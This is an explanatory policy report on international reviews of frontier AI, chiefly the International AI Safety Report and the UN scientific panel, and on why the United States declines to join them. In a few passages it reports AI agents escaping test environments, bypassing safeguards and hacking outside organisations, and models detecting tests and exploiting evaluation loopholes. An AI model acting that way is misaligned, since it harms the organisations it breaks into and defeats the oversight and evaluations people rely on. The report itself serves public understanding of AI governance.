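# International reviews of frontier AI when a major power stays out

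## What is an international review of frontier AI, and who runs the existing ones?

An international review of frontier AI is a study commissioned by several states or by an international body such as the United Nations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), distinguished these models from conventional tools because one model can serve many purposes, and added that AI's full potential is still unclear. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, so a review's findings quickly become outdated.

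Every review has a sponsor, which is the government, group of governments or other body that commissions the work, pays for it and sets its terms. The written terms, called the mandate or terms of reference, specify the review's subject, powers, members, deadline and form of output.

A review may be a scientific assessment or an inquiry. In a scientific assessment, experts summarise existing research without investigating a particular event. The best-known example outside AI is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In an inquiry, the reviewers gather their own evidence about particular events or practices and report findings. If an AI system broke into a company's computers, experts conducting an assessment would collect the published studies of how well AI systems can do such things, while the members of an inquiry would ask for the logs, interview the engineers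 and try to establish what happened. The two main international reviews of frontier AI now under way are both scientific assessments.

### Reviews, regulators and declarations

An international review of frontier AI ends in a report that no company or government has to act on. A regulator, by contrast, can give orders and punish those who disobey. The European Union has legislation that allows this for general-purpose AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) includes that legislation in its map of AI governance, alongside voluntary codes, technical standards and expert reports.

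AI security institutes, which some countries call AI safety institutes, are separate government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their staff learn about models first-hand, but the institutes may have no legal right to see a model and no authority to stop its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best known, but the Commons committee listed statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps it found.

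A summit declaration is a text that leaders sign to state what they want. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published with 22 signatories. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They mention recent incidents in a single sentence, without naming a company, and offer no new evidence. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation. In November, Canada, five other countries and ten companies signed a second text, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies included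 OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US and Chinese governments signed neither text, so a company may sign a declaration that its own government has not signed.

### The existing reviews

The older of the two assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026 with AISI as its secretariat. China backed it, but the United States, which had backed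 the first, did not.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025 to write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members launched the first, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report has findings in seven domains, from the trajectory of AI science to child safety.

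The panel presents its work at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a meeting of governments rather than a review. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members together with companies, academics and civil society. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

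Two other recent bodies are easy to confuse with these. Leaders from Rwanda, Salesforce and the UN's telecommunication agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. It brings together heads of state and technology executives, and its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues report on both and describe neither as a body that assesses frontier models.

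Demand for outside review grew sharply in 2026 because AI systems did things in the real world that their developers had not authorised. The Commons committee said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Because these incidents began in the developers' own tests, they weakened the case for leaving testing to developers. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that the companies' voluntary commitments were a start, but that safety would need enforceable standards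 and independent oversight. In September the UN panel responded with its first thematic brief, a short report between the annual ones, on the risk that humans lose control of AI agents. By the end of November the governor of the Bank of England had called for more international cooperation in testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026), and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promising to seek an AI compact when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact's principles would include independent verification, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

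### The stages of a review, and where a state can refuse

Scientists, companies and campaigners all take part in AI diplomacy, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states still have the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and how they carry out their commitments. A review has eight stages, and a government can withhold something at each one.

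The first is the commission. Britain launched the International AI Safety Report by inviting other states to support it, and a state could refuse by not adding its name. At the UN, an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2023 recommended a scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Member states agreed to the idea in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created the panel eleven months later. A state can refuse at the UN by voting no, but no state called for a vote on the panel, and the UN's record of the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is marked "Adopted without vote".

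Agreeing on the UN panel's mandate took several months of negotiation in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). By 17 July 2025, the draft was in its fourth revision and already restricted the panel to a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report (United Nations, 2025). Non-prescriptive means that the experts may describe evidence and options but may not recommend a policy. The UN General Assembly kept the phrase in the final resolution. A state that takes part in negotiations can oppose wording it dislikes, and its objection has the most influence under a consensus rule, where participants adopt a text only if none of them objects. Pouget and colleagues note that in the British case the UK government set the procedures by itself and gave the chair full editorial control, so other states could only accept or reject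 the terms.

According to Minkara at the UN's information centre in Washington, two UN agencies and a UN office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, Guterres put forward 40, and the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them to three-year terms ending 11 February 2029. The Philippine Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the panel, partly over what its delegate called "the nontransparent way" of choosing it. Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer of the United States among its members, along with Haitao Song and Jian Wang of China. The July 2025 draft had members serve in their personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments, and their presence does not commit those governments to anything.

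Evidence is the fourth stage. Reviewers can read published research without any government's approval, and both existing reviews depend on it. Pouget and colleagues found that the first International AI Safety Report had no channel for taking in classified or proprietary data. They saw this as a weakness, because much of the newest information about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. The UN panel's task is also to analyse existing research. Unpublished material, such as internal test results or incident logs, reaches reviewers only if its holder agrees to share it or a government compels the holder to do so. Laboratories remain free to refuse, although in September Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

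Governments may get to comment during drafting. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 nations, the EU and the UN read the text of the International AI Safety Report and could record dissent. The Irish representative dissented over the interim edition, noting a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". Recording dissent is the mildest form of refusal available, since the disagreement is published but the text stands.

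The IPCC has a much stricter approval process. Before it publishes a summary for policymakers, representatives of 195 governments have to approve the text line by line. This makes it hard for governments to disown the result later, but a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. The process may also make the reports less candid, since critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a political compromise. Pouget and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks for the UN. In 2024 they advised it to build something like the IPCC, with governments deeply involved, and leave a fast annual study of advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. The General Assembly did roughly the opposite and created an independent panel with a yearly deadline. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*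 describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". This design made the panel faster, and it launched its first report ten months after the Assembly created it. It is unclear whether governments will feel bound by findings they had no hand in approving.

A state can still decline to back a review when it is published, as the United States did with the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the review is published anyway.

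The last stage is the government response, which a government can refuse to give simply by staying silent. The Global Dialogue at least requires the panel's report to be put before governments. The United States was represented in Geneva at working level, by a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, recorded by Tanner and colleagues, also pointed out that the panel has a three-year term while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Unless the Assembly extends that mandate, there will be no Dialogue meeting to consider any report the panel writes after May 2027.

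### How concentrated frontier development is

How much a refusal damages a review depends on which country refuses. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the rest. Computing power is a reasonable but imperfect guide to frontier development. Developers need enormous amounts of it to train the most capable models, but the figures cover only the machines that researchers know about, and they show where those machines are rather than who uses them.

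Counting models instead narrows the American lead, but the United States and China still produce most of them. According to the panel's figures, which Marks & Clerk cite in *The United Nations first scientific report on AI*, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 (55%), those in China 35 (33%) and those everywhere else 13 (again about a tenth).

These two countries are therefore the major powers in this report, meaning states whose absence leaves a large share of frontier AI development outside a review. Most of the sponsors and signatories are middle powers, which have diplomatic and market weight but only a small share of that development. Britain, Canada, Germany and Singapore can commission, staff and publish a review among themselves, but most of the computers used for frontier AI, and most of the people who could explain what happened on them, are in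 countries where these four have no authority.

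## Why do major powers decline to take part?

A government that objects to an international review can refuse to help in several ways, some far more damaging than others. The mildest is to decline to sign a non-binding text. Voting against a review puts the objection on record, although a small minority in the UN General Assembly will be outvoted. If a government stays away from meetings, the other participants cannot question its officials. Withholding evidence or money does more damage because it leaves the reviewers with less to work with. A government probably does the most damage if it discourages its own companies and scientists from taking part, since they know things about frontier AI that no official knows.

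The United States has withheld signatures, voted no and stayed away. It is unclear from its public votes and speeches whether it has also refused a reviewer's request for evidence or money. American companies and scientists do not appear to be banned from taking part. Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue, which their government skipped, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Two American scientists sit on the UN panel, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call of November 2026. Private government pressure would be harder to detect, however, and Meta used its speech at the launch to recommend the White House's AI plan to other countries.

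### The American record

The refusals are fairly recent. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and a year later it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. But at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US government declined to sign a non-binding declaration that China signed. CSIS notes that even then, American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI.

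In August 2025 American diplomats still let the UN's AI panel through without calling for a vote, though they were willing to stand alone on another issue that day. At the same meeting, they called for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions.

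The United States made its opposition public on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Global Dialogue opened the next day without the United States.

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. UNRIC, a UN information centre, dates the vote to 12 February 2026 in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the 193 members have no recorded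 position. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

A different list of experts would probably not have satisfied Washington, because the American delegate also objected to the UN's role. She called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her objection to the panel's establishment "as currently constituted" could, on its own, be read as a complaint about its members.

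Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site. The United States also declined that month to back the second International AI Safety Report. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, according to The Irish Times. Kratsios returned to the Security Council that week with a slightly narrower position, accepting that governments might talk about AI but saying their dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

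On 19 November Trump repeated the refusal to the leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He also told them that super intelligence (SI), his administration's official term for AI, had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. A year earlier, Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". So the administration now speaks of AI's dangers more readily than it did in 2025, but it has not softened its opposition to international oversight.

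### The American case and the replies to it

Behind the slogans about globalism are several distinct arguments, and they do not work equally well against every kind of review.

The simplest reason is that the United States is ahead. After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times. If every country opens its laboratories, the country with the best ones gives away the most and learns the least. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead for security, because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

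The risk of revealing sensitive information to rivals is a serious objection to an inquiry that would collect logs, internal test results or details of how a company trains its models. It is a poor reason to oppose the UN panel, whose members synthesise existing research that anyone in Beijing can also read. The United States could have supported the panel without giving it access to any laboratory.

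A related argument is that China would exploit any international body. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned of growing Chinese Communist Party influence over international governance efforts and made countering it a policy goal. The administration also accuses China of taking American technology. A White House memorandum, described in a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mainly in China to distil American frontier models (train new models on their answers). An official who believes this has little reason to trust Chinese participants to handle shared information honestly.

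But a state that leaves a body also gives up its influence there. CSIS observes that the administration could have countered China by leading within the UN but instead tried to shrink the UN's role, leaving a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The administration's own dealings with Beijing weaken the argument further. According to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, Bessent said in November that the two governments would discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Test methods are surely more sensitive than a summary of published papers. Washington's best answer is that in a bilateral exchange it decides what to hand over and can stop at any time.

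American officials also fear bureaucracy. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", and the Action Plan criticised many international efforts for favouring "burdensome regulations". The UN panel, however, has a non-prescriptive mandate and cannot regulate anybody. Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that "science informs, but humans decide".

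That reply is correct about the panel as it stands, but it does not fully answer Kratsios's worry about drift, because some of the panel's supporters do want it to lead to international rules. The UN advisory body that proposed the panel in 2024 also proposed a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral governance framework. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to consider following its approach to climate change, including "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". In climate policy, the scientific panel came before the treaty. The American suspicion that an assessment may be a first step towards regulation is therefore reasonable. It is less clear that refusing to take part helps. A convention would bind only the states that joined it, so the United States could take part in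 the science and still reject the treaty, and it would have more say over what conclusions were drawn from the findings.

American diplomats put sovereignty first when they voted against the panel. Their delegate said that AI would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. On this view, elected national governments should manage such an important technology, and an assembly in which most members build no frontier models should not supervise the few that do. American doubts about the panel itself had some support from other delegates. Ukraine's delegate said that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, and he warned of a conflict of interest. The British delegate, who supported the panel, urged its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and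 handling disagreements.

Other governments care about sovereignty too. CSIS found that many developing countries stressed it in the negotiations but backed the panel anyway because they wanted to help shape it. Frontier AI also affects countries that don't build it. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, as Hürriyet Daily News recalled in its report on the APEC meeting, and Australia had no say in how the company tested them. A strict sovereignty argument should give Australians some claim to know what happened, and an American refusal to cooperate with any outside review would deny them that.

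The last argument is that national governments and the industry can do the job better themselves. Its strength depends on what the US government has set up.

### What Washington does instead

At home, the main instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

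Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, examined the Accord's gaps in a Project Syndicate essay published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The companies promise to identify and fix safety problems, but the Accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for reporting. There is no federal reporting law either. Some states have passed their own, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. Lee and Hedlin want binding rules for the auditors, and they want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay them so that no company picks its own auditor.

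The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created separately, is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacking and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers. The main federal testing body is the Commerce Department's centre for super intelligence standards and innovation, CAISSI. Lee and Hedlin report that its annual budget is $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. British developers released only one notable model in 2025, so the American government has far more to test with about a sixth of the money. This weakens its claim that it can supervise the industry by itself.

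Abroad, the United States has preferred to deal with China directly. The two governments agreed on a formal AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). At the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel through which each side could contact the other about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry also confirmed the channel (Wu, 2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

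VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was still not operating by mid-November and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly. A more basic difficulty, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that leading companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information they would need to send warnings through the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ slightly. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also included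 a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had specifically agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding Bessent described goes beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which said only that humans must decide on the use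 of nuclear weapons. But it could not replace a UN review, because the UN's Dialogue excludes military uses of AI.

At a press briefing on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI between their two countries. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The promise was striking because he had told the APEC leaders a day earlier that he would let nobody control the technology. For now, the meeting has produced only a spoken understanding about weapons and a promise of further talks, neither of which an outside expert can check.

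Washington also works with larger groups when it can choose the members. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and semiconductors, which it founded in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that these six countries, along with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a San Francisco Declaration. They will cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks. VOA reports that the State Department said at the founding that the aim was to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, and denied wanting to isolate any particular country.

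The US government has consistently turned down universal forums and texts whose terms it does not control. It is willing to cooperate on AI in other settings, and recruited nine partners to Pax Silica, although that does not assess frontier models and so is no substitute for a review. It is also willing to discuss safety with a rival, since it is negotiating guardrails with Xi. Officials say they are defending innovation and sovereignty, and they may well mean it, but a wish to set the terms explains more of the record than either.

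### China's support and its limits

Chinese officials object to Pax Silica in much the same language that American officials use against the UN. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "exclusive small circles" served a handful of major powers that wanted to monopolise technology. He wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon, with an important role for the UN.

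China's actions fit this position. It signed the Paris declaration in 2025 and voted for the UN panel's members in 2026. But it did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models, even though the signatories also want to work through the UN. This may be because the call asks for mandatory independent testing before release and international reporting of incidents, and Chinese laboratories would have to comply with both. A framework that requires consensus is much safer for China, which could block any obligation it disliked.

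China gains several benefits from supporting the UN and gives up little. Many developing countries want help with computing power, skills and access to AI more than they want studies of catastrophic risk, and Chinese diplomats support them. The diplomats warned in 2025 against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and after the vote on the panel they asked its members to treat capacity-building as a core issue. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). UN meetings also let Chinese officials attack American export controls before an international audience. In a 2025 Security Council debate on AI, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS concludes that the Chinese leadership sees UN-based governance as a way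 to weaken American leadership and build soft power.

China's support may still be sincere. Chinese laboratories face the same technical problems as American ones, and Xi raised the need for human control directly with Trump. Governments also often back an institution for selfish reasons and later find themselves bound by it. But the panel reads published research, so voting for it doesn't oblige China to disclose anything and is weak evidence of openness.

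Conditions inside China are better evidence, though mixed. The government has far more power over its technology companies than the US government has over its own. Delo's essayists report that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently called for safety testing, ways to trace models and safeguards against loss of control. Officials have also visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But the cyberspace regulator shares oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning agency and others, and none of them specialises in AI safety. Many of the most technically skilled experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's best models or internal logs. Foreign reviewers are unlikely to see those logs if Chinese evaluators cannot.

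Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the models without asking permission. This helps foreign scientists more than speeches at the UN do. However, outsiders can't learn about incidents inside a company from the weights, and companies may stop publishing them for their most capable models. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, are preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Companies could release green models in full. They would release yellow models in stages, with structured access for vetted researchers, and hold back red models until a review was complete.

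China does not compare favourably with the United States on incident disclosure. The disclosures that drove demand for outside review in 2026 came from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The US government is the most hostile to international review, yet its companies have supplied much of the public evidence about how frontier systems fail. China has voted for the UN's review, but its vote does not oblige Chinese companies to supply comparable evidence about their own systems. China also objects to exclusive groupings while negotiating AI safety with the United States alone.

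## How do a sponsor's conditions limit what a review can say?

Suppose a government asks whether developers should have to stop training an AI model once it passes a capability threshold, and resume only after independent experts have checked it. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra precautions, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Governments are already close to asking this question. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories of the September 2026 call for control. The signatories have not agreed where any threshold should lie.

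To answer fully, reviewers would have to explain whether anyone can measure the ability reliably, what dangers lie above the threshold, what would be lost in a halt, and who would evade it. They would then have to judge whether the extra safety justifies the losses. Sponsors' conditions determine how much of this they may discuss.

The British government set its conditions for the International AI Safety Report in a short statement at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The UN General Assembly set the conditions for its panel in resolution 79/325, which it adopted on 26 August 2025 after several drafts. Sponsors sometimes have to negotiate terms with the state they want to study, as the World Health Organization did with China before the study of COVID-19's origins.

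### Subject matter

The UK government set a "narrowly defined scope" in its commissioning statement, *State of the Science Report* (2023), asking for a review of the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. Bengio and his co-writers later narrowed the scope themselves. Their first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One reason Bengio gave was that a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN panel, which had a broad remit from the General Assembly to cover the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI.

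The Safety Report has about fifty pages on risk management and seven on biological and chemical risks. In its domain findings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered management, governance and reliability in about three pages, and security and environmental effects in another three. The panel also had to cover farming, schools, jobs, minority languages and child safety. An official who wanted to know how well threshold tests work would learn more from the Safety Report. But the official might also ask how a training halt would affect countries still waiting for AI's benefits, and the panel has the better mandate for that question.

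Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that a narrow focus on advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including, in their view, China and France. But they thought a wider scope would slow the work and create more room for disagreement.

Both sponsors also limited the reviewers to existing research, so neither group can test whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can only report other people's test results and how far to trust them.

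### The military exclusion

The General Assembly excluded military AI entirely from the panel's work, and the wording became stricter as negotiations went on. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" only described the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. By 24 June the negotiators had added that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. In the 17 July draft they extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), kept that wording. The July change mattered most for the scientists because it stopped them from mentioning relevant military findings, which a limit on the resolution alone might have allowed.

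The clause is in the preamble, where UN resolutions usually give background, rather than among the numbered decisions, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats it as binding. Its July report leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons. The panel also concluded that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies was outside its mandate where the use concerned the military domain.

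The panel may discuss terrorist groups but not state weapons programmes, which makes the threshold question harder to answer properly. A model that can help design a pathogen could be useful to either, and it has crossed the threshold in both cases. The panel also cannot examine the most obvious loophole in a training halt, an exemption for armed forces and their contractors. If a company could restart a halted training run under a defence contract, the halt would achieve little.

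UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes the civilian domain, while the UN panel's resolution excludes the military one. Armies and companies can use the same general-purpose model, so each resolution covers only part of its risks. The Bletchley statement has no military exclusion, so the Safety Report has more freedom here than the UN panel.

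### The ban on recommendations

Under the British terms, the Safety Report "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations". The General Assembly asked the panel for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, wording close to what the IPCC has long used. The 2026 Safety Report states its own rule a little more loosely, saying that it makes no "specific" policy recommendations. All of these wordings allow reviewers to describe a policy, estimate its effects and report that the present arrangements are failing.

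The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used much of this freedom when it discussed thresholds. It reported that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that the developers defined those thresholds themselves, without external verification. It compared AI unfavourably with drugs and aircraft, which independent assessors examine, and wrote that without such assessment the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Most readers can guess what the panel wants, but it is not allowed to say that governments should require independent checks, let alone that training should stop until a developer passes them.

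The panel does not apply the ban on recommendations evenly. When it discussed AI for neglected languages and cultures, it wrote that "proactive investment is needed", which is effectively a recommendation. On the more contentious subject of testing, it listed possible "responses", including harder tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release, without saying which of them governments should require. Hardly any government objects to investment in languages, but several would object to compulsory inspection of their companies. Such a ban may therefore restrain authors most on controversial questions, where governments most need advice.

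The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives evidence on both sides of the threshold question. It says that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025. Several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This suggests that developers can act on a threshold before they have proof of harm. But the report also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets training resume once a model passes a test, because an unsafe model might pass.

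The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw came closer to an endorsement in his foreword, where he called capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments "practical approaches". An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model shows a particular ability. A politician can therefore use the foreword to praise a policy tool that the report's scientists are not allowed to recommend.

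National politicians have more freedom in their own inquiries. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on training and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps, and ended its report with recommendations. Under their mandates, the three groups could answer different parts of the threshold question.

| Part of the question | Safety Report | UN panel | Commons committee |
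|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell when a model has crossed the threshold? | Yes, from existing research | Yes, from existing research | Yes, and it can question witnesses |
| What would a halt cost countries that hope to benefit from AI? | Only in passing, because it focuses on risks | Yes | Yes, mainly for Britain |
| Would a military exemption defeat the halt? | Yes, where research exists | No | Doubtful, because it oversees the business department |
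| Should governments impose the halt? | No | No | Yes |

### Experts, staff and money

A sponsor can influence a review by choosing who writes it, even if it never edits the text. Under the UN resolution, no more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the panel's own figures, but only four of the 40 seats. This spread of members gives the panel a better claim to speak for the world, and probably helps explain why it wrote so much about the unequal distribution of AI. It may also leave fewer members with first-hand knowledge of frontier training runs. A finding on thresholds also has to satisfy a large and varied group. Members affirm only "broad" agreement with the report and don't have to endorse every point.

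The UN General Assembly required candidates for its scientific panel on AI to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and to keep the disclosures current if appointed, but it did not require anyone to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not settled how its independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". If the panel ever concluded that training halts were impractical, for example, readers would want to know which members had worked for or advised an AI company.

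Britain used a simpler procedure for the Safety Report. It chose Bengio as chair and asked for a "diverse group of leading AI academics" to support him, with no quota by country. Nearly all of the 33 writers named in the 2026 edition work at institutions in Europe or North America, and one works at Concordia AI in Beijing. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, but they "provided technical feedback only". The writing team is therefore close to frontier research but has a weaker claim to represent everyone else.

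The secretariat is another possible source of influence. The UK government has agreed to provide it until the participating countries find a long-term home for the report. Nine of the 14 secretariat members named in the 2026 edition work for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other five are at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. If governments ever required independent checks before training could resume, AISI would be an obvious candidate to carry them out. Its staff are therefore supporting writers who have to judge whether such checks work. This does not seem to have softened the text, which says plainly that reliable testing before release has become harder, but a less scrupulous sponsor could abuse the same arrangement.

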